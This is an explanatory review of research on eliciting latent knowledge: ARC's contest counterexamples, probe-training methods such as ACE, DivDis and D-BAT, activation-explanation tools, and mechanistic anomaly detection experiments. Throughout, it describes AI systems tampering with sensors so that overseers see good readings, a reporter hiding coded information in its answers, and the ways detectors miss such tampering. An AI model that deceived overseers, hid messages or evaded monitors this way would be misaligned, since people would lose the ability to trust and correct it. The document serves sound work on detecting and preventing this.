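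The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its contest and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample published by then. The organisers then described new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

One group of proposals rewarded varied answers to favor a translator, which can answer differently in worlds that look identical on camera. A simulator can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a seed for generating random numbers. If a person watching the video would think the diamond 90% likely to be safe, the simulator can answer "yes" for 90% of the possible seeds and "no" for the rest. Its answers then change with the predictor's state without tracking whether the diamond is safe.

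A stricter version rewards answers that help another AI, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's activations. It is hard to earn this reward through random variation, but the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Requiring short, consistent answers would make this harder. The reporter could still use its answers about things people can't check, such as events on the dark side of the moon, to encode information. People also can't check whether hidden tampering occurred, so the reporter might use that answer for its code.

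Other entrants tried to make the reporter unable to simulate a person. A second model would try to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, including how people answer when they are unsure, and training would penalise the reporter if the second model succeeded. The reply is that a program can be scrambled so that it gives the same answers but its parts are useless for other tasks. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, a scrambled simulator can still be simpler than a translator. The penalty also would not rule out a sensor probe, because copying a forecast requires no model of a person.

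The table summarises six other groups of proposals from the Alignment Research Center's review:

| Proposal | Why it might favour a translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how many activations the reporter reads | A simulator needs the whole predicted video | Fewer activations may determine what people will believe than what is true |
| Require similar answers for similar internal states | If a robber raises a fake screen slightly faster, human beliefs can change abruptly | A predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning |
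| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the video | A simulator loses the information it needs | The compressor may simulate a person and keep only that person's answers |
| Edit the predictor's state to change one answer, then check the others | A translator's answers correspond to causes inside the predictor | The reporter may treat a tiny edit as a coded instruction and invent suitable answers |
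| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Each translator needs only a small update | A predictor may start to use a new way of reasoning that is easier to simulate around than to translate |
| Make the predictor use a model of human reasoning for part of its work | An accurate description of events gets useful help | The predictor may describe an imaginary computer that runs whatever calculation it needs |

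Another proposal was to train a model on judgments from increasingly careful evaluators, label each judgment with the evaluator's quality, and then ask the model for a perfect evaluator's judgment. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may behave badly when given a quality level that never occurred in training.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on a small scale. The researchers trained a language model to judge users' answers to one-digit additions, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and training left out the least suggestible third of the range. When the researchers specified an evaluator with no suggestibility, the false-positive rate was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. But three of the nine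 training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree. The method can therefore extrapolate to a better evaluator, at least on sums the model can probably do already, but not reliably.

### The worst case and the likely case

The predictor in the counterexamples above is enormous but has a short description, uses concepts far from human ones, and sometimes computes what people will believe before it computes what is true. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center asked for methods that work even when all these features occur together, or for an argument that they can't occur together. Critics could also assume that training finds the reporter with the lowest total loss, however contrived.

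Christiano explains this standard in *My research methodology*. The goal is an algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story of serious failure. This is much harder to achieve than good results on current models, but thinking of one failure story is often easier than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and researchers can use simple, extreme cases. Another reason for the standard is that methods that work on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, and Christiano and colleagues fear there would be too little time to find replacements.

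The Alignment Research Center itself says that these situations may never come up in practice. For instance, if a single neuron shows whether the diamond is there, a translator is much simpler than a simulator, and a complexity penalty would probably favor the translator.

There is some evidence that training favours simple solutions even without a penalty. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks learned simpler functions first. This is encouraging if the probe's alternative to reporting the truth is to model human reasoning, but worrying with yes/no sensors, because the simplest function that fits the trusted labels may be one that reports the predicted sensor readings.

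Christiano and colleagues doubt that messy networks will make honest reporting easier, but they expect the messiness to affect when problems appear. In a deliberately oversimplified example, they suggest that a method that works for tidy predictors with up to 10⁹ parameters might work for messy ones with up to 10¹², because most of the extra parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

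The experiments so far provide little evidence about which side is right. Mallen and colleagues included a squared-weight penalty in their logistic regression but kept its strength fixed, so their results don't show what the penalty contributed. Neither they nor Harris and colleagues used a model trained to forecast sensors.

Christiano and colleagues would still use penalties if they had to oversee a powerful AI at short notice. They would train reporters with many combinations of penalties, including one for reading late variables, and add the strongest consistency checks they could find. They also hope that better penalties could force even a bad reporter to contain a direct translator, along with shortcuts that sometimes give wrong answers. People could then try to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that penalties could produce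 such a reporter, but put the chance below 50%.

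## Can both targets be learned and the right one chosen?

A training penalty works only if it makes training favour the state probe over every other probe that fits the trusted labels. A less demanding plan is to learn more than one of these probes and choose between them afterwards. Researchers attach several output classifiers, called *heads*, to one network. They train the heads to agree on the trusted set and disagree on some unlabelled examples. In the vault example, they hope that one head becomes a state probe and another a sensor probe.

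This uses information that the trusted set lacks. The untrusted set contains fake positives, and a state probe and a sensor probe must disagree on them, even though nobody knows which examples they are.

### Training two heads to disagree

The method of Daniels and colleagues is called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. With two heads, let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be their probabilities of "yes" for an example x. The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy (CE) on the trusted set, added up over both heads:

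trusted loss = average of [CE(p₁(x), y) + CE(p₂(x), y)]

The second part uses the N unlabelled examples. For each one, ACE computes the probability that head 1 outputs "no" and head 2 outputs "yes":

q(x) = (1 − p₁(x)) · p₂(x)

The user sets a minimum rate r at which the two concepts are assumed to differ. ACE selects the k examples with the largest q(x), where k is rN rounded down, and treats "no" and "yes" as the correct labels for the two heads there:

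disagreement loss = −(1/k) × sum over the selected examples of [log(1 − p₁(x)) + log p₂(x)]

Training minimises the trusted loss plus a multiple of the disagreement loss. ACE repeats the selection for every batch and raises r gradually from zero, so the heads first separate on the few examples where they already differ most. The general version also selects examples for the opposite pattern, where head 1 outputs "yes" and head 2 "no", but Daniels and colleagues don't use this pattern for tampering.

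### One update on four plans

The earlier example with two coordinates shows how this breaks the tie. Trusted positives are at (1, 3) and trusted negatives at (−1, −3), where the first coordinate is the state and the second is the sensor forecast. Suppose training on these gives head 1 weights of (0.8, 0.6) and head 2 weights of (0.2, 1.0). The unlabelled set has four plans, and the assumed rate is 25%, so k is 1.

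| Unlabelled plan | Activations | Heads 1 and 2 before | q | Heads 1 and 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan, diamond safe | (1, 3) | 0.93, 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.83, 0.97 |
| Complicated plan, diamond safe | (1, 2) | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.80, 0.91 |
| Theft in plain view | (−1, −3) | 0.07, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17, 0.03 |
| **Theft behind a recording** | **(−1, 3)** | **0.73, 0.94** | **0.25** | **0.41, 0.95** |

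Both heads initially classify the hidden theft as acceptable, but head 1 does so with less confidence, so ACE selects that plan. Head 1's loss gradient on this plan is 0.73 × (−1, 3). With a step size of 0.2, this adds 0.15 to the state weight and subtracts 0.44 from the sensor weight. The trusted examples add 0.01 to the state weight and 0.04 to the sensor weight. Head 1's weights are then about (0.96, 0.20), and it classifies the theft as unacceptable. Head 2's weights barely change, to about (0.20, 1.06), because it already gave the assigned answer.

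The trusted examples can only push the weights along (1, 3), but the selected plan pushes head 1 along (1, −3). From then on, head 1 can fit both kinds of example only if the state contributes more to its score than the forecast does.

This worked because the heads happened to differ most on the right plan. If head 1 had given the complicated safe plan 0.6 instead of 0.88, that plan's q would have been 0.36, and ACE would have trained head 1 to reject it. A rate of 50% would also have caused trouble, because ACE would have selected both the hidden theft and the complicated safe plan.

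### The rates that earlier methods assume

Two methods from 2022 also train classifiers to disagree, but neither lets the user set how often. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which penalises the mutual information between the classifier heads' answers on unlabelled data. Mutual information is zero when knowing one answer doesn't help in guessing the other. Lee, Yao and Finn chose this penalty over plain disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature.

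Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, penalise agreement on every unlabelled example. Their method, D-BAT, follows from a worst-case argument. Suppose some classifier is right on both the trusted and the new data. Then the error of a first classifier on the new data can't exceed its largest disagreement there with any classifier that fits the trusted labels, because the right one is among them. D-BAT therefore trains a second classifier to fit the trusted labels while minimising

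agreement loss = average of −log[p₁(x)(1 − p₂(x)) + (1 − p₁(x))p₂(x)]

Pagliardini and colleagues train the classifiers one after the other because training them together was unstable.

This gives a cautious bound on the first classifier's error, but the second classifier may not be the right one. If the first is a sensor probe, the loss rewards the second for rejecting every untrusted plan with good readings and approving every theft that the sensors show.

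Daniels and colleagues proved when the correct pair of concepts minimizes each loss. For D-BAT, the two concepts must differ on every unlabelled example, and for DivDis, they must differ as often as two independent concepts would. For ACE, the assumed minimum rate of difference only has to be no higher than the true rate.

In the vault's untrusted set, a tenth of the programs are fake positives. If the diamond is gone whenever a reading is bad, the state is "yes" for 40% of programs and the aggregated reading for 50%. Independent answers would differ on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of them. The last column below gives the penalty for a state probe and a sensor probe that are always right and output 0.99 or 0.01:

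| Method | Rate of disagreement it assumes | Lowest penalty with these outputs | Penalty for the correct pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 50% for this mix | About 0 | 0.37 |
| D-BAT | 100% | 0.02 | 3.5 |
| ACE, minimum rate 10% | 10% or more | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Experiments on images and text broadly agree with the proofs. Daniels and colleagues used six datasets, including one in which each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled pictures, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. In the unlabelled pictures, they broke this pairing at rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with an assumed minimum of 10% did best at a true rate of 10%, DivDis did best relative to its other results at 50%, and D-BAT at 100%.

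Benoit, Jiang and colleagues had already found the same two peaks for DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from those peaks, and neither adding heads nor changing the penalty strength recovered the lost accuracy.

### ACE on the tampering datasets

Daniels and colleagues then tried ACE and DivDis on the vault programs and the generated stories. They trained sensor predictors from CodeGen-350M for the vault and Pythia-1B for the stories, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. They compared both methods with others, including the plain forecast, a probe trained on the trusted set, and probing for evidence of tampering. Neither ACE nor DivDis used the untrusted readings.

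| Method | Vault | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE | Within 0.01 of the best | Well above the baselines, below the best |
| DivDis | Above the baselines, below ACE | Above the baselines, further below ACE |

Daniels and colleagues caution against comparing numbers across the two papers because the winning scores are higher than in the original benchmark. Roger and colleagues also used a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, for the stories. The ranking within the new experiment is more informative because all the methods ran under the same conditions.

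ACE had an advantage because its assumed minimum of 10% matched the share of fakes in the vault's untrusted set, which developers would not normally know. The unlabelled data also contained failed tampering attempts, so the result doesn't show how well ACE would work against an agent whose tampering never fails. But ACE ignored the untrusted readings and performed nearly as well as a method that depends on them, which is better evidence for it than its results on pictures of digits and vehicles.

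### Guessing the rate

Developers could estimate the rate by running ACE with several minimum rates and comparing the disagreement loss on held-out data. As long as the minimum is below the true rate, there are enough real disagreements to meet it, and the loss should stay low. If the minimum is above the true rate, ACE has to select examples on which the concepts agree, and the loss should rise. Daniels and colleagues found that this gave a very strong signal on two sets of artificially joined pictures and a moderate one on two sets of real photographs. But they used true labels to decide how large a rise should count, so they haven't shown that the rule works without them.

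If tampering were rare, too high a minimum would make ACE select many programs that aren't fakes. With a minimum of 10%, it selects about 2,000 of the 20,000 untrusted vault programs. If only 1% were fakes, at least 1,800 of those selected would not be. A very low minimum avoids this, but training then does less to separate the heads. ACE with a minimum of 10% did worse as the true rate rose, even though that rate never fell below the assumed minimum.

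### Heads that differ over the wrong thing

Even with the right rate, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the heads have learned the intended concepts. The untrusted vault programs include 8,000 real positives. Suppose head 2 is a sensor probe, and head 1 answers correctly on the trusted set but rejects the 2,000 most complicated real positives and approves every fake. The two heads then differ on exactly 10% of the untrusted set, so their loss is as low as the correct pair's, but head 1 has an AUROC of 0.375, which is worse than guessing.

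Daniels and colleagues name this as a basic limitation. They say it is a particular danger with tampering because untrusted examples are consistently harder than trusted ones, so the heads can easily use difficulty to disagree. They suggest combining ACE with a penalty on differences between the activations for trusted and untrusted data, which would make difficulty less useful to the heads. The penalty might also remove traces of tampering, since those too occur only in the untrusted set.

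Benoit and colleagues proved that adding heads guarantees little. For n new examples, up to 2n − 1 classifiers can all differ from each other on at least half of them without any being right on more than half. With two examples whose true answers are "yes, yes", three such classifiers output "yes, no", "no, yes" and "no, no". The proof shows that disagreement alone isn't enough, and that the network must also have some bias towards the intended concept. It doesn't show that this failure happens in practice, because trained networks are not arbitrary lists of answers.

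Their experiments support this. Increasing the number of heads from two to five didn't meaningfully improve results, and DivDis got worse with many more, up to 64. The choice of network mattered more, since replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered performance by up to 20 percentage points. The best combination also varied between datasets. If the candidates don't include a state probe, no later choice among them can make up for that.

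### Picking the state probe

If one of the heads is a state probe, it may be simple to recognise. Daniels and colleagues reason that an agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the state and the readings can differ only when the outcome is bad and the readings are good. The state probe is then the head that outputs "no" wherever the two heads disagree. ACE trains head 1 to output "no" on the selected examples, so the choice of head 1 is fixed before training starts.

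The premise is too strong for the vault, where some programs overwrite a function although the diamond stays safe. But the rule needs only a weaker premise, that a good outcome always produces good readings. Roger and colleagues built their datasets so that this almost always holds. The table compares three candidates, the last of which detects any interference with the sensors, including accidental damage:

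| Case | State probe | Sensor probe | Interference detector, where "no" means interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stolen, sensors fooled | No | Yes | No |
| Diamond safe, functions overwritten anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diamond safe, camera broken | **Yes** | **No** | No |

In the last case the rule picks the wrong head, because the sensor probe is the one that outputs "no". The same happens if outsiders make a success look like a failure, as hackers do in some of the stories. A few such cases would do little harm if the choice were based on many examples, but a vault with unreliable cameras might have more broken sensors than thefts.

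Developers know the sensor readings on the untrusted set, so a safer way to recognise the sensor probe is to check which head matches the aggregated reading there. This check works however the heads differ. Developers could also replace head 2 with the known readings and train only head 1 to disagree with them, though Daniels and colleagues did not test this.

Neither approach distinguishes the state probe from the interference detector. The detector passes both checks because it outputs "no" on every fake positive and doesn't simply repeat the readings. This may be acceptable for discouraging tampering, but the detector would also reject safe plans from the second row and approve a theft that fooled the sensors in a way it had never learned to recognise.

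### What a few true labels could add

True labels could settle some of these cases, and choosing between heads takes far fewer labels than training one. When two heads disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one is right. Suppose the state probe is right on 90% of the examples where they disagree. If we label one of those examples at random and choose the head that got it right, we choose the state probe 90% of the time. If we label three and choose the head that got the majority right, we choose it 97% of the time, and with five, 99%.

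To choose a head, Lee and colleagues label the examples on which the heads differ most. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, one label was enough to find the better head. In another test, the labelled photographs showed land birds only on land and waterbirds only on water. With four labels from the new data, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain a classifier. Training the heads to disagree was essential, since choosing between two ordinary, independently trained classifiers gave only 36% accuracy on the hardest group of photographs, compared with 82% for DivDis.

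In the vault example, developers could spend their whole budget investigating a handful of plans. But the plans whose outcomes they can determine may be the ones that use familiar tricks, and on those a state probe and an interference detector give the same answer. A tampered vault with the diamond still safe inside would be a more useful case to label, because the probe and the detector would give different answers.

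Lee and colleagues also chose between heads without new labels, by mapping which part of a picture affected each head's output. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. This method is harder to apply to a plan to protect a diamond, because the same line of code may affect both the diamond and the readings.

### Reading activations as text

A tool that puts activations into words might help with the choice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn a list of activations into a short text, and another to recover the activations from that text alone. The first copy is rewarded when the recovered activations are close to the originals. Training starts from summaries of the input and penalises changes in writing style, which keeps the texts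 readable.

One of their cases resembles a sensor giving a false reading. They gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and had reused that answer. A separate method, which traces the causes of an output, supported this. The tool's result corresponds to the sensor reading, and the model's own calculation corresponds to its estimate of the true state. Unlike a sensor predictor, the model was not trained to forecast what the tool would return.

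Developers could read such texts for plans on which the heads differ. Repeated mentions of a missing diamond would support the head that outputs "no". But single claims deserve little trust. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four released versions of the tool and found that 76% to 93% of the claims contradicted the input text or had no support in it. Another language model that saw only the generated texts could still classify properties of the input with 79% to 86% accuracy. The error figures may also include some accurate claims, since a text could correctly report a conclusion that the model had drawn but the input didn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise relying on general themes and on claims that recur at several positions in the input.

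*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a deeper objection. Accurately recovering activations from a text shows that the text identifies them, but not that it describes them truly. On the trusted set, "the diamond is safe" and "the sensors will show a diamond" apply to the same plans, so either identifies the same activations. Adding tampered plans forces the texts to distinguish more cases, but the tool could still use "the diamond is safe" for every plan with good readings and mark the thefts with some unrelated phrase.

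Šekrst and Geld prefer to test an explanation by changing the internal state it describes and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. This test would work if a sensor might later reveal that the diamond is missing. If the sensors are permanently frozen, changing the predictor's estimate of the diamond's location should not change a correct forecast of their readings.

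## Can one detect that good readings arose for an unusual reason?

People might be able to detect tampering without a probe for the true state. On the trusted set, the predictor forecasts good readings because the diamond is still there. If people could capture that reason, they could check whether it also accounts for a new forecast, and distrust the forecast if it doesn't. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, who helped develop the idea, describes the aim as detecting bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

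### The normal reason for a forecast

When the predictor forecasts images of a diamond, millions of pixels form a pattern that matches across cameras and hardly changes from one frame to the next. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a *mechanistic explanation* of this pattern, which shows how the predictor's weights produce it from the inputs. Saying that training rewarded accurate forecasts and that real cameras behave this way is not enough, because that explanation fits a forecast of tampering just as well.

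The explanation depends on how the predictor works. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object whose properties stay the same. A more complex one might simulate atoms and light, in which case the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC is looking for a weaker standard than proof, based on heuristic arguments such as assuming that two quantities are independent unless something connects them. It doesn't expect anyone to prove from the more complex predictor's weights that diamonds tend to stay where they are.

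This method only requires people to know that the good readings in the trusted set didn't come from tampering. They don't have to find a variable for "the diamond is in the vault" or know how the predictor represents diamonds. The method also avoids the tie between the state probe and the sensor probe, because it compares how the predictor arrives at the same forecast in different cases.

This approach might work even if the predictor goes straight from "someone will freeze the feed" to "the readings will be good" without computing what happens to the diamond. A state probe would then have no representation of the diamond to detect, but the predictor would still be reaching its forecast differently than it does on trusted examples.

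### A swap between two frames

When a robber swaps the diamond for a look-alike between two frames of video, every pixel stays the same. Normally this happens because the diamond's atoms stay in place, but here it happens because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way.

The normal explanation fails even if the robber swaps the diamond for a copy that matches it atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond usually stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but a swap is a huge disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement. If the robber instead feeds the cameras a recording, a different step of the explanation fails, because the image no longer comes from light reflected by the diamond. ARC suggests that if a robber's action left the diamond on camera for the fully normal reason, we could define that action as not stealing it.

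### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

ARC proposes testing the idea in a small grid with walls, a diamond and rocks of various weights and colours. The diamond sits on a pressure plate that reports the weight on it, and two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push the rocks and the diamond. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid. The predictor receives the starting layout and the robot's actions, and predicts the readings of all three sensors at every step.

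The robot could protect the diamond by trapping the robber. Alternatively, diamond-coloured rocks could end up in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight on the plate, so that the readings stay good after the diamond is gone. A detector has to separate these two cases, although the forecasts are the same. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, which is a different task:

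| What happens | Unusual input? | Unusual reason for good readings? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar layout, and the robber never reaches the diamond | No | No |
| Strange new maze, and the robber never reaches the diamond | Yes | No |
| Familiar layout and ordinary-looking moves, but rocks replace the diamond | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The robot traps the robber, which never happened in the trusted set | Yes | **Unclear** |

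Another of ARC's test worlds uses the Game of Life. In the trusted examples, one sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after another does, because a single moving pattern called a glider passes both. The detector has to distinguish this from two separate gliders that happen to arrive with the same timing.

ARC expects that training a classifier would be enough to solve these small problems, because simulating a person's reasoning would be no easier than reading the true state. That may be too optimistic, since a probe that copies the predicted readings would be simpler than either.

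### How much of a forecast is normal?

The function f(x) measures how strongly the predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear safe, and E[f] is its average over the trusted set. For a new example x*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that make f vary on the trusted set.

In the simplest case, each good forecast has exactly one reason. People don't know which reasons are bad, but if they prepare the trusted set carefully, they may be able to assume that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of its good forecasts. (The share may be above zero even without any tampering, because the predictor may give tampering a small probability.) A set of reasons is then "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good forecasts. A new forecast passes only if every plausibly good set accounts for it, which here means that its reason must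 have a share greater than ε. The shares below are invented:

| Reason for the good forecast | Share in the trusted set | ε = 1% | ε = 0.5% | ε = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 90% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The lock holds | 9% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| An alarm scares the thief away | 0.9% | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.1% | Flag | Flag | Pass |

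If ε is too large, the rule flags a rare but honest defence, and if it is too small, tampering passes. Whatever the value of ε, the rule flags any reason with a share of zero, so it catches a completely new trick but also flags a completely new defence.

### Distances between activations

Nobody can yet compute such explanations for a large network, so the experiments use a substitute. They measure how far the activations on a new example are from those on trusted examples. Mallen and colleagues tried this in 2023 on their quirky models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". For each question, they collected the outputs of probes on every layer in a list x. They used Alice's easy questions to compute the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together. Their anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance:

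d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

A deviation counts for more in directions where the trusted examples vary little. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the trusted examples lie at (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Suppose each coordinate also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a third coordinate represents some harmless novelty that is absent from the trusted set, where it contains only noise:

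| Example | State | Sensor forecast | Harmless novelty | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar real positive | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Fake positive | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Diamond safe, sensor broken | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Diamond safe, new kind of defence | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.1 |

The fake positive stands out, although a probe trained by gradient descent on the same examples would accept it. But the new kind of defence stands out even more.

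In the experiment, the best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. This is encouraging because the detectors were fitted only to Alice's easy questions, so her hard ones were new to them but harmless. But Mallen and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to choose a threshold that accepts hard questions answered truthfully when all the trusted examples are easy.

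The test was also easier than it looks. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later pointed out that a detector could score perfectly by checking only which of the two names was in the prompt.

### More names and another model

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made that shortcut harder to use. They fine-tuned models to behave like Alice when given any of 16 names and like Bob when given any of 16 others. The trusted examples used four of the Alice names, and the test examples used the other twelve Alice names and twelve of the Bob names. On most tasks, the extra names made detection harder or no easier.

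The researchers tried many detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares two of these detectors. The activation detector also uses unlabelled test examples, and gives extra weight to directions in which they vary more than the trusted examples do. The effects detector uses only trusted examples. It estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the final answer, then checks whether that pattern of contributions is isolated from the trusted ones. The numbers are AUROCs for separating Bob's questions from Alice's:

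| Task | Activations, Mistral | Activations, Llama | Effects, Mistral | Effects, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Review sentiment | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| School science | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
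| **Average over all tasks tested** | **0.94** | **0.79** | **0.85** | **0.73** |

The effects detector is closer to ARC's idea because it examines how the model produces its answer. On Mistral, it did very well at judging whether one sentence implies another, while the same scoring rule applied to plain activations was near chance at 0.51. But averaged over all tasks, the two versions did equally well. Most of the activation-based detectors made nearly the same distinctions, so trying more of them added little.

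On Mistral, the activation detector reached 0.93 even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, so it was detecting more than Bob's errors. A similar detector for the vault might flag tampering that leaves the diamond in place.

EleutherAI's plots also show the problem of harmless novelty in a real network. In a middle layer of Mistral, on the population questions, Bob's examples differed from Alice's along the main direction of variation, while Alice's hard examples differed from her easy ones along the second. Someone without labels would see two departures from the trusted examples and could not tell which was harmless.

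### Why Llama was harder

Some of Llama's scores were low because the model hadn't properly learned to behave differently for Bob. Johnston and colleagues give two inconsistent lists of the tasks where this happened. Neither list includes city populations or sentiment, yet both detectors in the table were still close to chance on populations. School science is a poor test because almost all the easy statements were true and almost all the hard ones were false.

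In a later update, EleutherAI suggests that Llama's activations differed less between Alice and Bob. The group measured this separation at each layer as

S = (distance between Alice's and Bob's average activations)² / total variance of the activations

Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. This describes the problem more than it explains it, because a detector based on distance can hardly succeed if the two groups overlap. S also doesn't help predict where a detector will fail, since computing it requires knowing which examples are Bob's.

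Llama's answers were less confident than Mistral's, but the separation in Llama's outputs was only weakly related to the separation in its activations. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

None of these experiments used a sensor predictor or an explanation of the kind ARC wants. They are evidence against simple distance measures, but they don't show whether a better explanation of why a model produced its output would work.

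### Nanobots and new drills

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues that harmless novelty would remain a problem even with a better account of reasons. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place without having left the vault. No trusted example involved nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary between usual and unusual reasons for good readings would put this case on the usual side and tampering on the unusual side.

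Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, even when a robber uses a somewhat different drill. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations. Matolcsi doubts the disagreement is meaningful yet, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

ARC had itself pointed out in 2022 that if the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a detector might flag a clever defence as readily as tampering. It argued that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still do more than people can, sometimes with plans that no human could understand. Even so, one ARC researcher responding to Matolcsi's series of posts counted false alarms among the most worrying objections.

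The false alarms do little harm if a familiar plan, such as using an ordinary lock, would also protect the diamond. But if only nanobots can stop nanobots, the detector rejects every plan that would work. A broader trusted set would reduce this problem, but people would have to verify that none of the new examples involved tampering.

### Where the sensors' causes meet

ARC's first suggestion for accepting new defences uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. On the trusted set, their readings agree because both depend on whether the diamond is there. A clever defence protects the diamond in a new way, but the diamond's presence still affects both sensors as usual. If someone tampers with each sensor separately, the readings no longer depend on whether the diamond is there.

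Of the partial explanations that account for almost all of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set and for each reading separately on the new example, the proposed test picks the one that accounts for the least agreement on the new example. After a clever defence, any explanation of the separate readings has to include "the diamond is safe", which the explanation of the trusted set already links to agreement between the sensors, so the agreement is explained too. After tampering, an explanation can include the effect on each sensor but leave out any link between tampering and agreement. This leaves the agreement unexplained, so the test flags the example.

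Exclusion fine-tuning, a method from Roger and colleagues, is a practical technique roughly related to this idea. It stops training the aggregated forecast on untrusted positives.

The test might still miss a good enough copy. If a single rock in ARC's grid has both the colour and the weight of the diamond, pushing it onto the plate makes both readings good through a shared cause. Whether the test flags this depends on whether the predictor's explanation relies on "the diamond is there" or "something with this colour and weight is there". ARC said in 2022 that it had mostly set this approach aside until it knew how its explanations would work.

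### Deleting parts of a plan

Matolcsi describes a later ARC proposal to delete some of a plan's actions and check whether the predictor then forecasts camera readings that disagree. Like probing for evidence of tampering, this relies on half-finished tampering producing mixed readings. But it doesn't require an agent that sometimes fails, because the predictor can forecast the results of incomplete plans.

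Suppose a plan consists of a theft and three hacks, one for each of three cameras. There are 16 ways to keep or delete these four actions. Six of them keep the theft but only one or two of the hacks, so the cameras disagree. A plan with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ versions, too many to check, but deleting actions at random might reveal a disagreement quickly. Matolcsi considers this the least worrying of the objections.

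A more serious problem arises if the robber hacks any undefended camera to show a diamond. Suppose the AI plans to protect the diamond and defend all three cameras. Six of the 16 versions of that plan leave the diamond unprotected and defend only one or two cameras, so the cameras disagree as often as they did for the thief's plan. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution for it.

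An AI could also hire people to do the tampering. Deleting the order to hire them prevents the whole attack, so no version of the plan produces mixed readings. ARC might then delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will hack the second camera", instead of actions. But Matolcsi points out that the explanation of an honest success also includes facts such as gravity staying constant, and nobody knows whether deleting one of those would make the predicted picture incoherent.

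ARC also studied an easier problem, in which a fast model's behavior counts as anomalous when its answer differs from that of a slow, trusted model. The detector has to identify these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this version. In chess, for example, the slow model might search every line of play while the fast one is a neural network. The two often choose the same move, but their computations may have no parts that correspond.

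### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

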